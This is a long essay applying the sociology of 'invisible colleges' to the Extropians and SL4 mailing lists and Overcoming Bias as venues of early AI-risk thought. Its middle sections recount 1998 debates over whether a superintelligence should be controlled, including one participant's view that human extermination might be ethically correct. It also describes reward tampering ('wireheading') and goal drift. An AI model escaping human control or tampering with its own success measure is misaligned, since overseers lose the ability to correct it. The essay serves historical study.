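# Mailing lists and blogs as invisible colleges of early AI risk thought

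## What is an invisible college?

Much of the early argument that advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe for humanity took place online, and many of the people involved held no academic post. A large part of it appeared in four venues. The Extropians were a mostly libertarian group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. They started a magazine in 1988 and an e-mail list in 1991. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started SL4 (short for "Shock Level 4"), a mailing list for discussing the most extreme future technologies. Overcoming Bias was a group blog with open comments from 2006 to 2009, and the forum LessWrong followed in 2009.

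Sociologists of science use the term "invisible college" for an informal network that carries a field's ideas between its formal publications. The American sociologist Diana Crane gave the term its best-known meaning in her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges*. She was describing professional researchers, who wrote for journals and supervised theses. *Faculty of 1000 and VIVO*, an article named after two online research services, describes how such researchers later took to blogs, wikis and social networking sites for their informal exchanges. Both works concern working scientists. Whether the term also suits a group of programmers, students and enthusiasts depends on what Crane and her predecessors meant by it.

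### Boyle's phrase and Price's problem

The phrase "invisible college" is three centuries older than its use in sociology. The natural philosopher Robert Boyle wrote of "our invisible college" in letters of 1646 and 1647, meaning a circle of acquaintances who wanted to gain knowledge by experiment. *Finding Scientific Communities In Citation Graphs* (2020) repeats the usual account, in which the name refers to the men who met around 1660 and became the Royal Society of London in 1663. Many historians now doubt that Boyle meant the Society's forerunners. Some think he meant the friends and correspondents of Samuel Hartlib, a Londoner whose career was passing on news by letter.

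Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, revived the phrase "invisible college" in 1963 to explain how scientists keep up with a literature that grows faster than anyone can read. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) estimated that the literature and manpower of science had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, growing a little less than a million-fold in total.

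Price argued that scientists mostly stop trying to keep up through print and instead form unofficial groups of at most about a hundred people who keep in touch directly. *Invisible college* (Harvey 2012), an entry in an online glossary of social research, reproduces the key passage from Price's 1963 book. Members send each other drafts, and drafts of drafts, long before anything reaches a journal. They get themselves invited to the same research centres and summer schools, so that within a few years everyone who matters has worked with everyone else. They are more loyal to the group than to their employers. The group also confers prestige, which mattered to Price because he thought publication had become too common to confer much.

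The figure of a hundred came from a rough idea of how many colleagues one person can deal with. In a passage quoted in Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985), Price pointed out that a whole country's scientists had once fitted within that limit and could simply found a Royal Society. Later, each specialty could have a society of that size. By the 1960s even small branches had outgrown the limit, and informal groups took over the role of these societies.

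Price looked for traces of these groups in citations. He found that new papers cite older work more or less at random but cite recent work in tight clumps, and that a typical clump represented about 100 authors, "give or take a factor of two". He thought such a clump often corresponded to the field's invisible college. He added that within any field, roughly the square root of the number of authors produces half the papers. In a country with a million publishing scientists, a thousand would produce half.

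These two ideas are still hard to reconcile, because the college could be either the whole cluster of a hundred or the elite within a larger group. *Scale-free identity* (2024) takes Price to mean the elite. In this reading, once a field passes a hundred scientists, a core forms that represents the whole field and whose members claim to be in touch with everyone else who matters. A field of several thousand people can then have an invisible college, but most of them are not in it.

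### What Crane asked

Citations cannot show whether two people have ever spoken. Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, recalled a small conference that Price held in his office at Yale for several researchers who were starting to study whether scientists in a research area talked to one another and formed social groups in any meaningful sense, or merely read each other's papers. If they only read each other's papers, the invisible college was a figure of speech.

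Crane studied two research areas, one in rural sociology on how farmers take up new techniques (221 authors) and one in algebra on the theory of finite groups (102 authors). She combined bibliographies of their publications with questionnaires about whom they dealt with.

In her 1969 paper on the rural sociologists, Crane argued that if the area had a social organisation, people who had published in it should have more ties with one another than with people who had not, and some of them should be more central than others. She asked by mail about several kinds of scientific relationship and let respondents name anyone they liked.

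Contrary to the first expectation, respondents named outsiders about as often as insiders. The split was 49 to 51, according to *Diana Crane* (2011), a blog summary of the paper. But mentions of outsiders were scattered, with only one person receiving more than ten, while the insiders' choices converged on a few people.

Crane sorted the authors by output and by whether they had stayed in the area. Among those who had stayed, eight "high producers" had written more than ten papers each, 11 authors had written between four and ten, and 33 "aspirants" had written fewer than four. Another nine had written between four and ten papers and then left. The remaining 86, more than half of the total, were "transients" who had written fewer than four papers before leaving.

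She then traced indirect ties with a method from the sociologist James Coleman. It uses a grid with the same names down the side and across the top, and a 1 wherever the person in the row named the person in the column. Multiplying the grid by itself counts the two-step routes from one person to another (A named B, who named C), and further multiplication finds longer chains. Almost all the indirect ties ran through the high producers. A tie to even one of them placed a less productive scientist in a large network of influence. The high producers also named each other, wrote papers with many of the other scientists and had supervised a number of their theses.

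So the rural sociologists did form a group, with a centre but no clear boundary. Crane's 1972 definition follows that finding. Harvey quotes it as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area". Most areas contain several teams of collaborators, each built around one or two productive people, and the college is the network through which those people link the teams. These leaders recruit newcomers and influence what they work on. Crane cautiously suggested that agreement on an area's basic ideas might start among the leaders and spread to others.

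The same leaders connect the area to others. Members of the college have strong ties from working together, while the ties between areas are weak ones between loose acquaintances, which link otherwise separate groups and carry new ideas in and out. Harvey cites a later summary of Crane's findings, which says that a scientist's position in the network affects how much existing research they know about and how quickly they hear news.

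### How a research area grows and declines

Crane wanted to explain growth as well as describe a network. She took over from Price the logistic or S-shaped curve, which also describes the spread of rumours and epidemics. If N is the number of people who have entered an area so far and K is the number it can finally attract, the curve follows from one equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The rate of entry depends on the number of people already inside, who can bring others in, and on the share of possible recruits still outside. Suppose an area can attract 200 people and r is 0.5 a year. With 10 members it gains about five a year, and with 100 it gains 25. With 190 it gains only about five again, because just 10 people are left to recruit.

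Crane matched each stage of this curve with a state of knowledge and a form of social life. Coser (1975) retold the sequence as a warning to his own discipline in *Two Methods in Search of a Substance*, a presidential address to American sociologists.

A research area grows slowly at first. An important discovery gives others a model to copy and attracts a few enthusiasts, who have little or no organisation. Much of the original thinking nonetheless happens at this stage. In *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969) studied 25 years of publications in one problem area of sociology and found that about a third of the innovations appeared when only 5 percent of the eventual authors had published.

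The curve then turns upwards as a few very productive scientists recruit and train students, decide which problems deserve attention and keep in touch with one another, and an invisible college forms around them. Each recruit can bring in more recruits, so growth becomes exponential. Crane argued that this does not happen where researchers have little personal contact, and that such areas add about the same number of papers each year.

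Saturation follows when the founding ideas wear out. The main problems are solved or have turned out to be intractable, and the original theories no longer cover what people find. Members specialise more narrowly and quarrel more. In the last stage new papers and new authors fall off, and those who stay on do increasingly refined work on increasingly small questions, unless a fresh theoretical lead starts another curve. (A running total of authors never falls, of course. The decline shows in the yearly additions.)

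On this account, an invisible college is a phase in a network's development, so a network that looks like one in its tenth year might not have looked like one in its second.

### Colleges and schools

Crane contrasted the invisible college with what she called a school, whose members uncritically accept a leader's system of ideas and reject outside influence. They may found their own journal, which lets them avoid referees from other areas. She compared schools to religious sects, which break away from a church over a neglected point of doctrine and soon expel members who stray from the approved view.

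Crane's example came from the psychologist David Krantz, who had studied the followers of B. F. Skinner. They worked on how rewards and punishments shape behaviour, and they and other psychologists largely ignored each other. Crane wrote that even the Skinnerians had only some of the characteristics of a school.

Crane had reason to hedge, because her theory also requires a research area to be partly closed to outside ideas. If members did not keep reading the same journals and repeating the same ideas, she wrote, their knowledge would never accumulate. Ideas from other areas keep the work from becoming "completely subjective and dogmatic". A college and a school therefore differ in how much criticism they admit and how they treat critics, and a group can gradually shift from one towards the other. Crane expected schools mainly in subjects without a settled paradigm, or shared model of good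 work, and she included the social sciences, the humanities and technology among these. By the same reasoning, a new subject with no agreed methods would be at risk of forming schools.

### What the critics said

Looking back in 1989, Crane called her model "in a sense, highly speculative" and the data behind it very limited. The model describes change over decades, but the empirical studies took place at a single point in time. Publication records can show an area's growth year by year, but a questionnaire sent out once cannot show who was talking to whom in the area's early days, so the match between each stage and its social structure was largely an inference. Crane added that later studies had mostly supported her model.

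The sociologist Warren Hagstrom, in a review quoted by Chubin, judged that a straight line or a plain exponential fitted most of Crane's graphs just as well as her S-shaped curve. This is a serious objection, since the S-shape was her evidence that growth spreads by personal contact. Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar went further, suggesting that such curves might be artefacts of counting, because an area has no natural boundary and the shape depends on which papers the researcher includes. Hagstrom also complained that Crane had almost nothing to say about the content of the work or the personalities involved. Crane conceded as much in 1989, when she said that the early studies had dealt much less with what scientists communicate than with how they do it.

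Daryl Chubin, who had compiled a bibliography of more than 300 items on research communities, preferred the term "research circles". These have no clear boundary, formal leader or fixed rules. Not everyone needs to know everyone else, and people belong to two or three circles at once and drop out of old ones. This is close to what Crane's questionnaire showed, and it avoids the formality that "college" suggests, but almost any set of people with a common interest would qualify.

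Scholars have also disagreed about whether an invisible college is a structure or a social process. Leah Lievrouw raised the issue in 1990. Researchers had been mapping colleges as structures, using citations and joint papers, although the idea had started as a social process in which people talked, wrote letters and passed drafts around. A map of formal links can miss the informal exchanges that made the college invisible. Alesia Zuccala tried to settle the matter in *Modeling the invisible college* (2006) by treating both structure and process as essential. Her definition, which *Scale-free identity* treats as the current one, describes interacting scholars who share a specialty, often publish on it, and communicate "both formally and informally" towards important goals in the subject, though they may work far apart. She advised anyone studying a college to look at the specialty, the people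 as social actors, and the setting in which they use information.

Lee Harvey's criticism is the most useful one for networks outside the universities. Harvey objects that the theory equates circulation with acceptance, so an idea that passes round the college counts as scientific knowledge regardless of who judged it or by what standard. The difference between circulation and acceptance may be small inside a university discipline, because the people who pass drafts around also referee for the journals, but it can be large elsewhere.

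### What happens when a star dies

Most of this argument rests on surveys and citation maps, which cannot easily separate the effect of a network from the talent of the people in it. The economists Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010) later addressed this problem in *Superstar Extinction* by studying what happened to the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly and prematurely. The collaborators had no control over when these deaths occurred, so the loss works almost like an experiment.

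In an earlier working paper, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 5,267 of the stars' coauthors at American medical schools. The stars had died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. The team matched nearly every coauthor to a similar scientist whose own eminent collaborator had lived, and compared their yearly publications, giving more weight to papers in more-cited journals. After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent. The lower figure counts only papers written without the star, so the loss of joint work does not explain the whole decline. It grew slowly, became statistically significant after three or four years, and showed no sign of reversing.

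Coauthors at the same institution as the star fared no worse than those far away, but coauthors whose own papers overlapped most with the star's in subject matter suffered an additional loss, which the paper puts at 12.2 percent. Ties to the committees that award federal research grants made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that stars matter mainly as patrons. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the stars had been a source of ideas for an invisible college spread across many workplaces. They also found no net loss among people who had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of a long author list, so full membership seems to require some real acquaintance.

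This is better evidence than Crane had, but it supports a narrower claim. Everyone in the sample had published with a star, so the results don't cover people who only corresponded with a star or read the star's work. The team also could not rule out that stars had helped their friends by speaking to journal editors.

A follow-up, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, covers 452 eminent scientists and their subfields. When one of these scientists died, their collaborators published less and non-collaborators published more. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a field's leadership while the eminent scientist was alive, and even afterwards they mainly entered fields that were less hostile to outside ideas. Crane's productive few can therefore keep people and ideas out of a field as well as bring them in, even when no one founds a sect.

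Taken together, Price, Crane and their critics supply six features that one can check against the records of an actual network:

1. Members regularly exchange drafts, questions and criticism outside formal publication. Letters or message archives can establish this; citations alone cannot.
2. They work on a common set of problems, and at least some of them publish on it.
3. A small core, of a hundred people at the very most, produces a large share of the work, and most other members connect to one another through that core.
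4. People in the core recruit. Newcomers can name the member who drew them in or trained them.
5. Members keep up ties with other fields, submit work to outside judges and tolerate dissent. A group that reviews only itself and drives out its critics is a school.
6. Numbers start low, climb fast and level off, and informal contact thickens as the climb begins. The curve by itself proves little, for Hagstrom's reason, so the timing of the contact has to match.

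## Who met on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, and how did AI become a danger there?

Crane had to send questionnaires to learn whom scientists talked to. The Extropians talked on a mailing list, so their conversations survive word for word, at least from 1996.

A mailing list has one e-mail address, and a program there forwards each message to every subscriber. Replies normally go back to the same address, so everyone receives the whole argument whether or not they take part. Writers quoted the lines they were answering and kept the subject line, which let software sort the messages into threads. From July 1996 the Extropians' messages also went onto a web page that anyone could browse by date, author or subject. Unlike Price's scientists, who had chosen who saw their drafts, someone who posted to the Extropians in 1998 could not tell who was reading.

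### The people on the list

Max More, a philosopher who edited the magazine *Extropy*, set up the Extropy Institute in 1990 with a friend who called himself Tom Morrow. The institute hosted the Extropians mailing list. *The Subculture*, a book chapter about the group, describes a community that grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. Members had their own handshake, some came to events dressed as space colonists, and several followed More and Morrow in taking new names.

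The best-known subscribers came from several fields. Robin Hanson, an economist, had a research post in health policy at Berkeley by 1998. Eric Drexler had popularised nanotechnology, the idea of building machines atom by atom. Hal Finney and Wei Dai were programmers interested in encryption, and Anders Sandberg was a Swedish neuroscientist. Nick Bostrom signed his messages from the philosophy department of the London School of Economics. Yudkowsky had no degree and was 17 in the autumn of 1996.

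Some of them joined after 1991. In June 1999 Yudkowsky thought the list might have started in 1996, so he probably joined around then. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the announcement of a searchable copy of the archive, repeats a list of notable members that also includes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange. This list of members doesn't show how often each of them posted.

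Some members had stronger academic credentials than the lists' subject matter suggests. Max More had a doctorate, and Hanson and Bostrom wrote from well-known universities. But these credentials had little to do with intelligent machines, and professors and teenagers alike were amateurs on that subject.

### How much they wrote, and what survives

When it opened, the searchable archive held about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, an average of about 45 messages a day and 65 per author. Its subject index for August 2000, headed *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages, or 53 a day. At two minutes each, a subscriber would have needed more than an hour and a half a day to read them all.

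At other times the list almost stopped. An automatic report for one week in late May 1994 counted 24 messages from 21 people, none of whom wrote more than twice. James Wilson (1994) forwarded the report, *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, to the cypherpunks, a mailing list about using cryptography to protect privacy. He joked that the Extropians had gone quiet since one of the cypherpunks had left them, so the week was a lull. The later average of 45 messages a day is about thirteen times as high, enough to carry several arguments at once.

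Few posts as early as Wilson's survive, because the 130,000 messages all date from July 1996 or later. When a subscriber asked for a complete archive that August, More (1996) replied that none existed for the first five years. Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that the earlier list had been private, and that nobody could forward a post without its writer's permission. Privacy, he wrote, let people speak their minds with some confidence that their employers would not hear of it, and some subscribers believed that sending copyrighted articles to a private list did not count as publishing them. The drawback, he thought, was that "anything of value that happened on that list is essentially lost".

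Yudkowsky learned of the gap in 1999 and, writing largely in capital letters, compared it to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Max More told him to relax, since he had kept practically everything himself "since it began in 1991 or 1992". Private copies therefore existed, but outsiders cannot read them, so the evidence for the Extropians' early years is mostly memoir. This matters for any comparison with Crane, who expected contact between members to increase just as an area starts to grow.

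AI was also a minority interest. The threads from August 2000 cover anti-ageing drugs, genetically modified crops, gun laws, Kosovo, oil reserves, copyright and the safety of soya, and only a handful of subject lines mention AI. In 1996 one subscriber, Eugene Leitl, had complained about how little of the discussion concerned technology. More (1996), in *Extropians list archives*, replied that the topics varied over time, with physics or neuroscience in one period and philosophy or culture in another. Many people on the list did not work on a common set of problems in Crane's sense, but a smaller circle worked on the question of what would happen after machines became cleverer than people.

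### Vinge's Singularity and Hanson's debate

That circle got its central idea from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology was about to create beings of greater than human intelligence, a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He expected the means to exist within thirty years. The reasoning behind a sudden change went back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine cleverer than its makers could design a still cleverer machine, which could then do the same.

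Yudkowsky turned this into an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first version to 18 November 1996. In its best-known passage, he supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. After two years they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has, in theory, become infinite.

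Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In August 1998 he told the Extropians list that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's version of it (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Vinge would reply, and anybody could join the discussion on the list for two weeks from 6 September.

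*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson's record of the discussion, lists everyone he invited. Minsky, Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the economist Hal Varian were invited but sent no comment. Of the thirteen people who did comment, three wrote science fiction and five were list regulars: Hanson himself, More, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky.

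The regulars also criticized these ideas. Hanson challenged the assumption behind runaway improvement that each improvement is as easy to make as the last. He argued that people usually make the easy improvements first, so students gain less from each further year of school and factory workers' gains tail off with practice. Max More doubted that even a superintelligence could change the world overnight, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. On the list, Finney questioned the popular comparison between people facing a superintelligence and insects facing people. He pointed out that butterflies understand almost nothing about humans but can predict enough to keep out of the way.

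Bostrom's comment had the most to do with danger. He argued that a superintelligence would have whatever values its makers gave it and would not drop them for nobler ones once it became clever enough. It could coherently devote itself to turning the matter of the universe into park benches, although he could not imagine why anyone would build such a thing. He allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but only if somebody made a serious mistake. His example closely resembles the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips. At a reunion debate in January 2026, Sandberg and Yudkowsky both said that they might have originated the paperclip example, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

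Yudkowsky, by contrast, declared in his comment that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He thought moral questions have true answers and that superintelligences are the most likely to find them. If they did exterminate people, he believed, it would be for reasons those people would accept if they were clever enough to understand them. The danger he saw in AI came from attempts to control it. Programmers who gave an AI a fixed goal, such as serving humans, could not be sure that the words "serve" and "humans" would keep their meaning.

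Vinge wrote that he felt such strong emotional sympathy with Yudkowsky's comment that he distrusted the feeling. He noted that many successful ideologies have told people that something is both good and inevitable. His worst case was a very fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, during an arms race between two states. He thought this might be a real extinction event.

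The debate did lead Vinge to weaken one claim. He had said that nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, but Hanson (1998) reported on 7 September that Vinge now meant only that it would be "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later Hanson gave up his larger aim, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes would follow superhuman minds. Still, Vinge's retreat mattered because, as Bostrom had argued in his comment, people who can know nothing about the world after the Singularity have no reason to try to make it go well.

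### One thread from December 1998

Bostrom and Yudkowsky returned to their disagreement in December, in a thread titled "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?". Yudkowsky had set out his case as a list of premises: nobody knows what the objective morality is, people can only assign probabilities to moral claims, and a superintelligence would be better placed to find out. He concluded that the right thing to do in the meantime was to bring superintelligence about.

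Paul Hughes had already objected that he would always choose survival over logic, because instinct had saved his life at least three times. Yudkowsky (1998) answered on 2 December that he trusted his instincts too, and had learned to do so when he first took the SAT, the American college entrance test.

On 4 December, Bostrom (1998) challenged the main premise. People may lack detailed and certain knowledge of morality, he wrote, but probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some moral truths, then the survival of those now alive may be among the things that count, and the timing of the Singularity matters. Bostrom felt "pretty sure" that delaying it by a year would be right if the delay greatly improved everyone's chances. He also expected the objection that the wish for human survival is just an accident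 of evolution, and answered that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too but are still real.

Yudkowsky replied three hours later. He admitted that he should have distinguished absolute knowledge from probable knowledge, but conceded little else. He was at least 90 percent sure that torture was not right, and would "cheerfully shoot such a torturer". But he argued that if human survival is a moral requirement, superintelligences will see that for themselves and act on it. If they turn out not to be bound by morality, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way of finding out except to try. He did not think delay was any safer, because the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

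Finney asked what a moral system was. He suggested imagining a simulated creature with several possible actions and a rule for choosing between them. Yudkowsky said this was almost exactly how he defined a moral system, and that he had once planned to program such a creature.

Bostrom then distinguished knowing what is good from wanting to do it. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and a superintelligence might work out what is right but have no motive to act on it. So he argued that its builders should give it strong moral drives, tied to a morality that puts great value on human survival.

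On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the builders got the values wrong or if two of the values conflicted, and whether Bostrom could define "human". An AI with too rigid a definition, he wrote, might keep people alive and screaming for trillions of years, forbidding them to copy their minds into computers or even to relieve their own boredom. He argued that any error in the original values would either cancel out or grow as the AI grew. He gave a 1 percent chance that built-in constraints could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He thought the builders should program the AI to look for correct answers, "not a particular set of answers". In any case, he wrote, the Singularity was like a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could divert, and making sure that superintelligences were kind to humans would be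 immoral.

Other subscribers were uneasy. Hughes quoted Yudkowsky's statement that extermination "may be the ethically correct thing to do" back at him. On 7 December Billy Brown (1998) agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of people could impose lasting constraints on such a complex system once it could modify itself. But he asked why anybody should build a "seed AI", one able to improve its own design, when doing so was extremely dangerous.

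Writing again that evening, Bostrom (1998) conceded that humanity might be finished if the builders got the AI's values wrong. He thought the risk was slim and that safeguards could reduce it, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision. He proposed to latch on to the truck early, before it picked up speed, and get into the driver's seat. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because people want to survive. And if human life did have great moral value, Yudkowsky's plan risked an enormous crime, so Yudkowsky should want some insurance against it. On the rest, Bostrom was content to "agree to disagree". Over the Christmas holiday, he hoped to write a paper on controlling a superintelligence.

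The thread led to one reworded premise but changed no one's mind. Within a week, though, the participants had set out three policies that people still argue about: build a superintelligence and trust its judgement, build one with human-friendly values, or don't build one. They had also recorded the main objection to each where anyone could look it up.

### Shock levels and the move to SL4

Because the Extropians list was open, newcomers kept reopening basic questions. In May 1998, More (1998) announced in *META* a plan to split the list in two. One half would be open to everyone, including opponents, and to any topic. The other would admit only members of the Extropy Institute, who could discuss ideas in depth without defending their basic values each time. A year later, More (1999) was considering whether to close the main list while the institute reviewed its purpose.

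Yudkowsky sorted people into "shock levels" by what technology they could hear about without alarm. The levels ran from 0, for people at ease with the technology already around them, to 4, for people who could calmly consider the Singularity and the end of life as we know it. He thought most people cannot think clearly about technology too many levels above what they are used to. Members of a list for Shock Level 4 could therefore skip arguing about whether such things were possible and start by discussing what to do about them.

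This is an appealing admission filter because it ignores degrees and jobs. But Yudkowsky soon noticed a flaw, complaining in October 2000 that almost everyone used the scale to describe what fascinated them, though it was supposed to measure what no longer shocked them. It is easier to be fascinated by an idea than to stay calm about it, and a list that selects for fascination will attract enthusiasts. Hanson's and More's best arguments in 1998 had been doubts about whether a sudden Singularity would happen at all, and members would also hear fewer such doubts on a list that treated the question as settled.

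Surviving messages show that SL4 was running by early 2000, although some accounts place its start around 2001. Rice dates the first e-mail to 6 February 2000. A message in the list's archive from Greg A, a company executive, quotes another that a subscriber sent to the SL4 address on 12 March 2000.

### Danger as the default

Yudkowsky's 1998 position assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind will reach the same moral truth wherever it starts. In a message of 25 March 1999, he wrote that he and another subscriber, Lee Daniel Crocker, would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas they started from, given enough intelligence (Yudkowsky 1999). He then mentioned that mature superintelligences might be "sensitive to the initial conditions", a possibility he said everybody else would have to weigh. This was the weak point in his position, because if they are, the outcome depends on who builds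 the first one and what goals they give it.

A year later, Yudkowsky had not obviously changed sides. On 18 March 2000 he was arguing with a subscriber called den Otter about errors that a superintelligence would be too clever to make, such as pursuing a means in a way that interferes with its end (Yudkowsky 2000). This claim is compatible with either view of the danger, because a mind that never loses sight of its goal is reassuring if the goal is good but very hard to stop if it is not.

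By then Yudkowsky was planning an organisation. In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he had asked the Extropians how their own institute and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, had found their money, volunteers and charters. He discussed the idea with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel at a Foresight gathering in May 2000, and in July they founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Later accounts describe it as an AI safety organisation from the start, but this may partly reflect hindsight, given what Yudkowsky was writing four months earlier.

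The messages show no single moment when subscribers came to see AI as a danger. An early subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that one of SL4's main questions was whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities) would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the subscriber eventually came to agree. The subscriber wrote this two decades later and admits to being hazy on dates, but the account fits what Yudkowsky published next, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long technical essay on how to design a self-improving AI that would keep goals good for humanity.

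AI is dangerous by default if most of the goals a powerful machine could have leave no room for people, and if nothing in intelligence itself corrects those goals. Harm would then require neither malice nor a rare accident, so the burden of proof falls on builders to show that they have solved the problem before they switch the machine on.

Most of this case had already appeared in the December 1998 thread, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky were on opposite sides. Bostrom's premise was that a superintelligence can know what is good and not care. Yudkowsky's were that small errors in a definition can lead to horrors, that such errors can grow as the AI improves itself, and that people cannot slow the process down. He had used these premises to argue against giving an AI any particular values. Once he stopped believing that an AI would find the right values on its own, the same premises became reasons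 for alarm. This reconstruction from the messages explains how he could reverse his conclusion and keep many of his arguments, but he may have reached his new view by another route.

*Creating Friendly AI* addressed problems that academic writers on machine ethics had mostly not discussed. One is "wireheading", in which an AI tampers with its own measure of success. Another is "subgoal stomp", in which a goal the AI pursued only as a means displaces the end it was meant to serve. The essay also shows the drawbacks of working outside a discipline. Yudkowsky cited hardly any of the earlier literature, and he wrote of "supergoals" and "subgoals" where philosophers already spoke of final and instrumental goals.

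The Extropians never accepted as a group that AI was dangerous by default. More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list, were still divided over it at their 2026 reunion. Mindplex reported that More stressed the risk of not having AGI, since it might save everyone now dying of old age. Yudkowsky had come to see Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers build AI systems with methods that don't let them inspect how the systems work.

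### The decline of SL4

The early subscriber remembers that SL4 began to die down after a couple of years and that much of the conversation moved to IRC, a system for live text chat. IRC brought scattered people together in real time, but it took up a great deal of their time and made it harder for a stranger to find an argument and follow it from the beginning. The chat channel faded in turn when Yudkowsky stopped coming. The Extropians list lasted longer. After technical trouble it restarted on a new platform, and the searchable archive of both versions now holds 256,000 messages from over twenty years.

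According to the same memoir, one reason for the lull was that many subscribers had accepted that AGI would be dangerous and then found that they could do nothing useful about it. The writer once failed at some basic probabilistic reasoning, which frustrated Yudkowsky so much that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The writer came to think that members lacked the habit of thinking well more than they lacked intelligence. By then Yudkowsky was increasingly absorbed in the psychology of human error, and at the end of 2006 he began to write about it on Hanson's new blog.

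## What did Overcoming Bias bring together?

Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006 with a post by Hanson on how to join. The subject was cognitive bias, the systematic mistakes human minds tend to make. Hanson invited posts on common patterns of self-deception, statistical tools for correcting them and social institutions that might discourage them, but did not mention AI.

Any subscriber to the Extropians list could start a thread. On Overcoming Bias, anyone could comment if they were polite, brief and on topic, but people who wanted to post first had to e-mail Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay. In a comment quoted in Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery*, Hanson said he preferred the word "forum" to "blog" because he thought contributors to a forum mainly talk to each other and don't mind if others listen or join in, whereas bloggers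 write for their readers. This made Overcoming Bias close to an invisible college whose discussions were public.

### The Oxford connection

Hanson wrote in his opening post that the forum was "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University". Bostrom had founded this small research group in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, counts the blog as part of its early outreach in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Hanson became a research associate at the institute at about the time he started blogging. Readers took the blog for an Oxford publication, and one blogger, nameandnature (2008), introduced it to friends as one.

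In practice the tie was fairly loose. Hanson taught at George Mason University in Virginia, and would-be contributors wrote to him there. He warned in his opening post that neither the institute nor the university endorsed anyone's views. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, none of the organisations listed as supporters ever paid the contributors to blog. Oxford mainly contributed its name and some of the writers.

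Both came through Bostrom, who had joined the Extropians in the 1990s while earning degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom wrote in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005) that they had wanted a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism, free of the cultishness that critics saw in earlier groups. According to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, he finished his doctorate in London in 2000, lectured at Yale and moved to Oxford on a fellowship in 2003.

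The money for an institute came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and author. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom learned from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. In 2005 Martin gave more than £70 million, then the largest gift in Oxford's history. A small part paid for a few researchers for three years. Institute legend says that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner, but Ough could trace the story only at second hand.

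Bostrom fits Crane's account of how ideas travel between research areas. He had loose acquaintances among both the transhumanists and the Oxford philosophers, and few other people had links to both. At first, though, he could not bring much of the argument about AI from one group to the other. The institute had three salaried researchers besides him, who had to publish work that other academics would recognise, and much of its early research was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that members discussed the danger from AI for years before it became a core part of their academic research. Still, the self-taught Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

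### Economists, philosophers and amateurs

Midas Oracle, a website about prediction markets, expected 14 authors at the launch. (In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a forecast.) *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early snapshot of the blog that lists 21 authors. The table below sorts them into four groups by occupation. The last column counts their posts up to 14 December 2006, using the table in LessWrong's wiki page *Overcoming Bias*.

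| Background | Contributors | Posts in the first 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Robin Hanson, David Balan, Justin Wolfers, Eric Zitzewitz | 24 |
| Oxford institute | Nick Bostrom, Guy Kahane, Rebecca Roache, Anders Sandberg, Nicholas Shackel | 5 |
| Other scholars and researchers | Erik Angner, Paul Gowder, Michael Huemer, David Pennock, Eric Schliesser | 1 |
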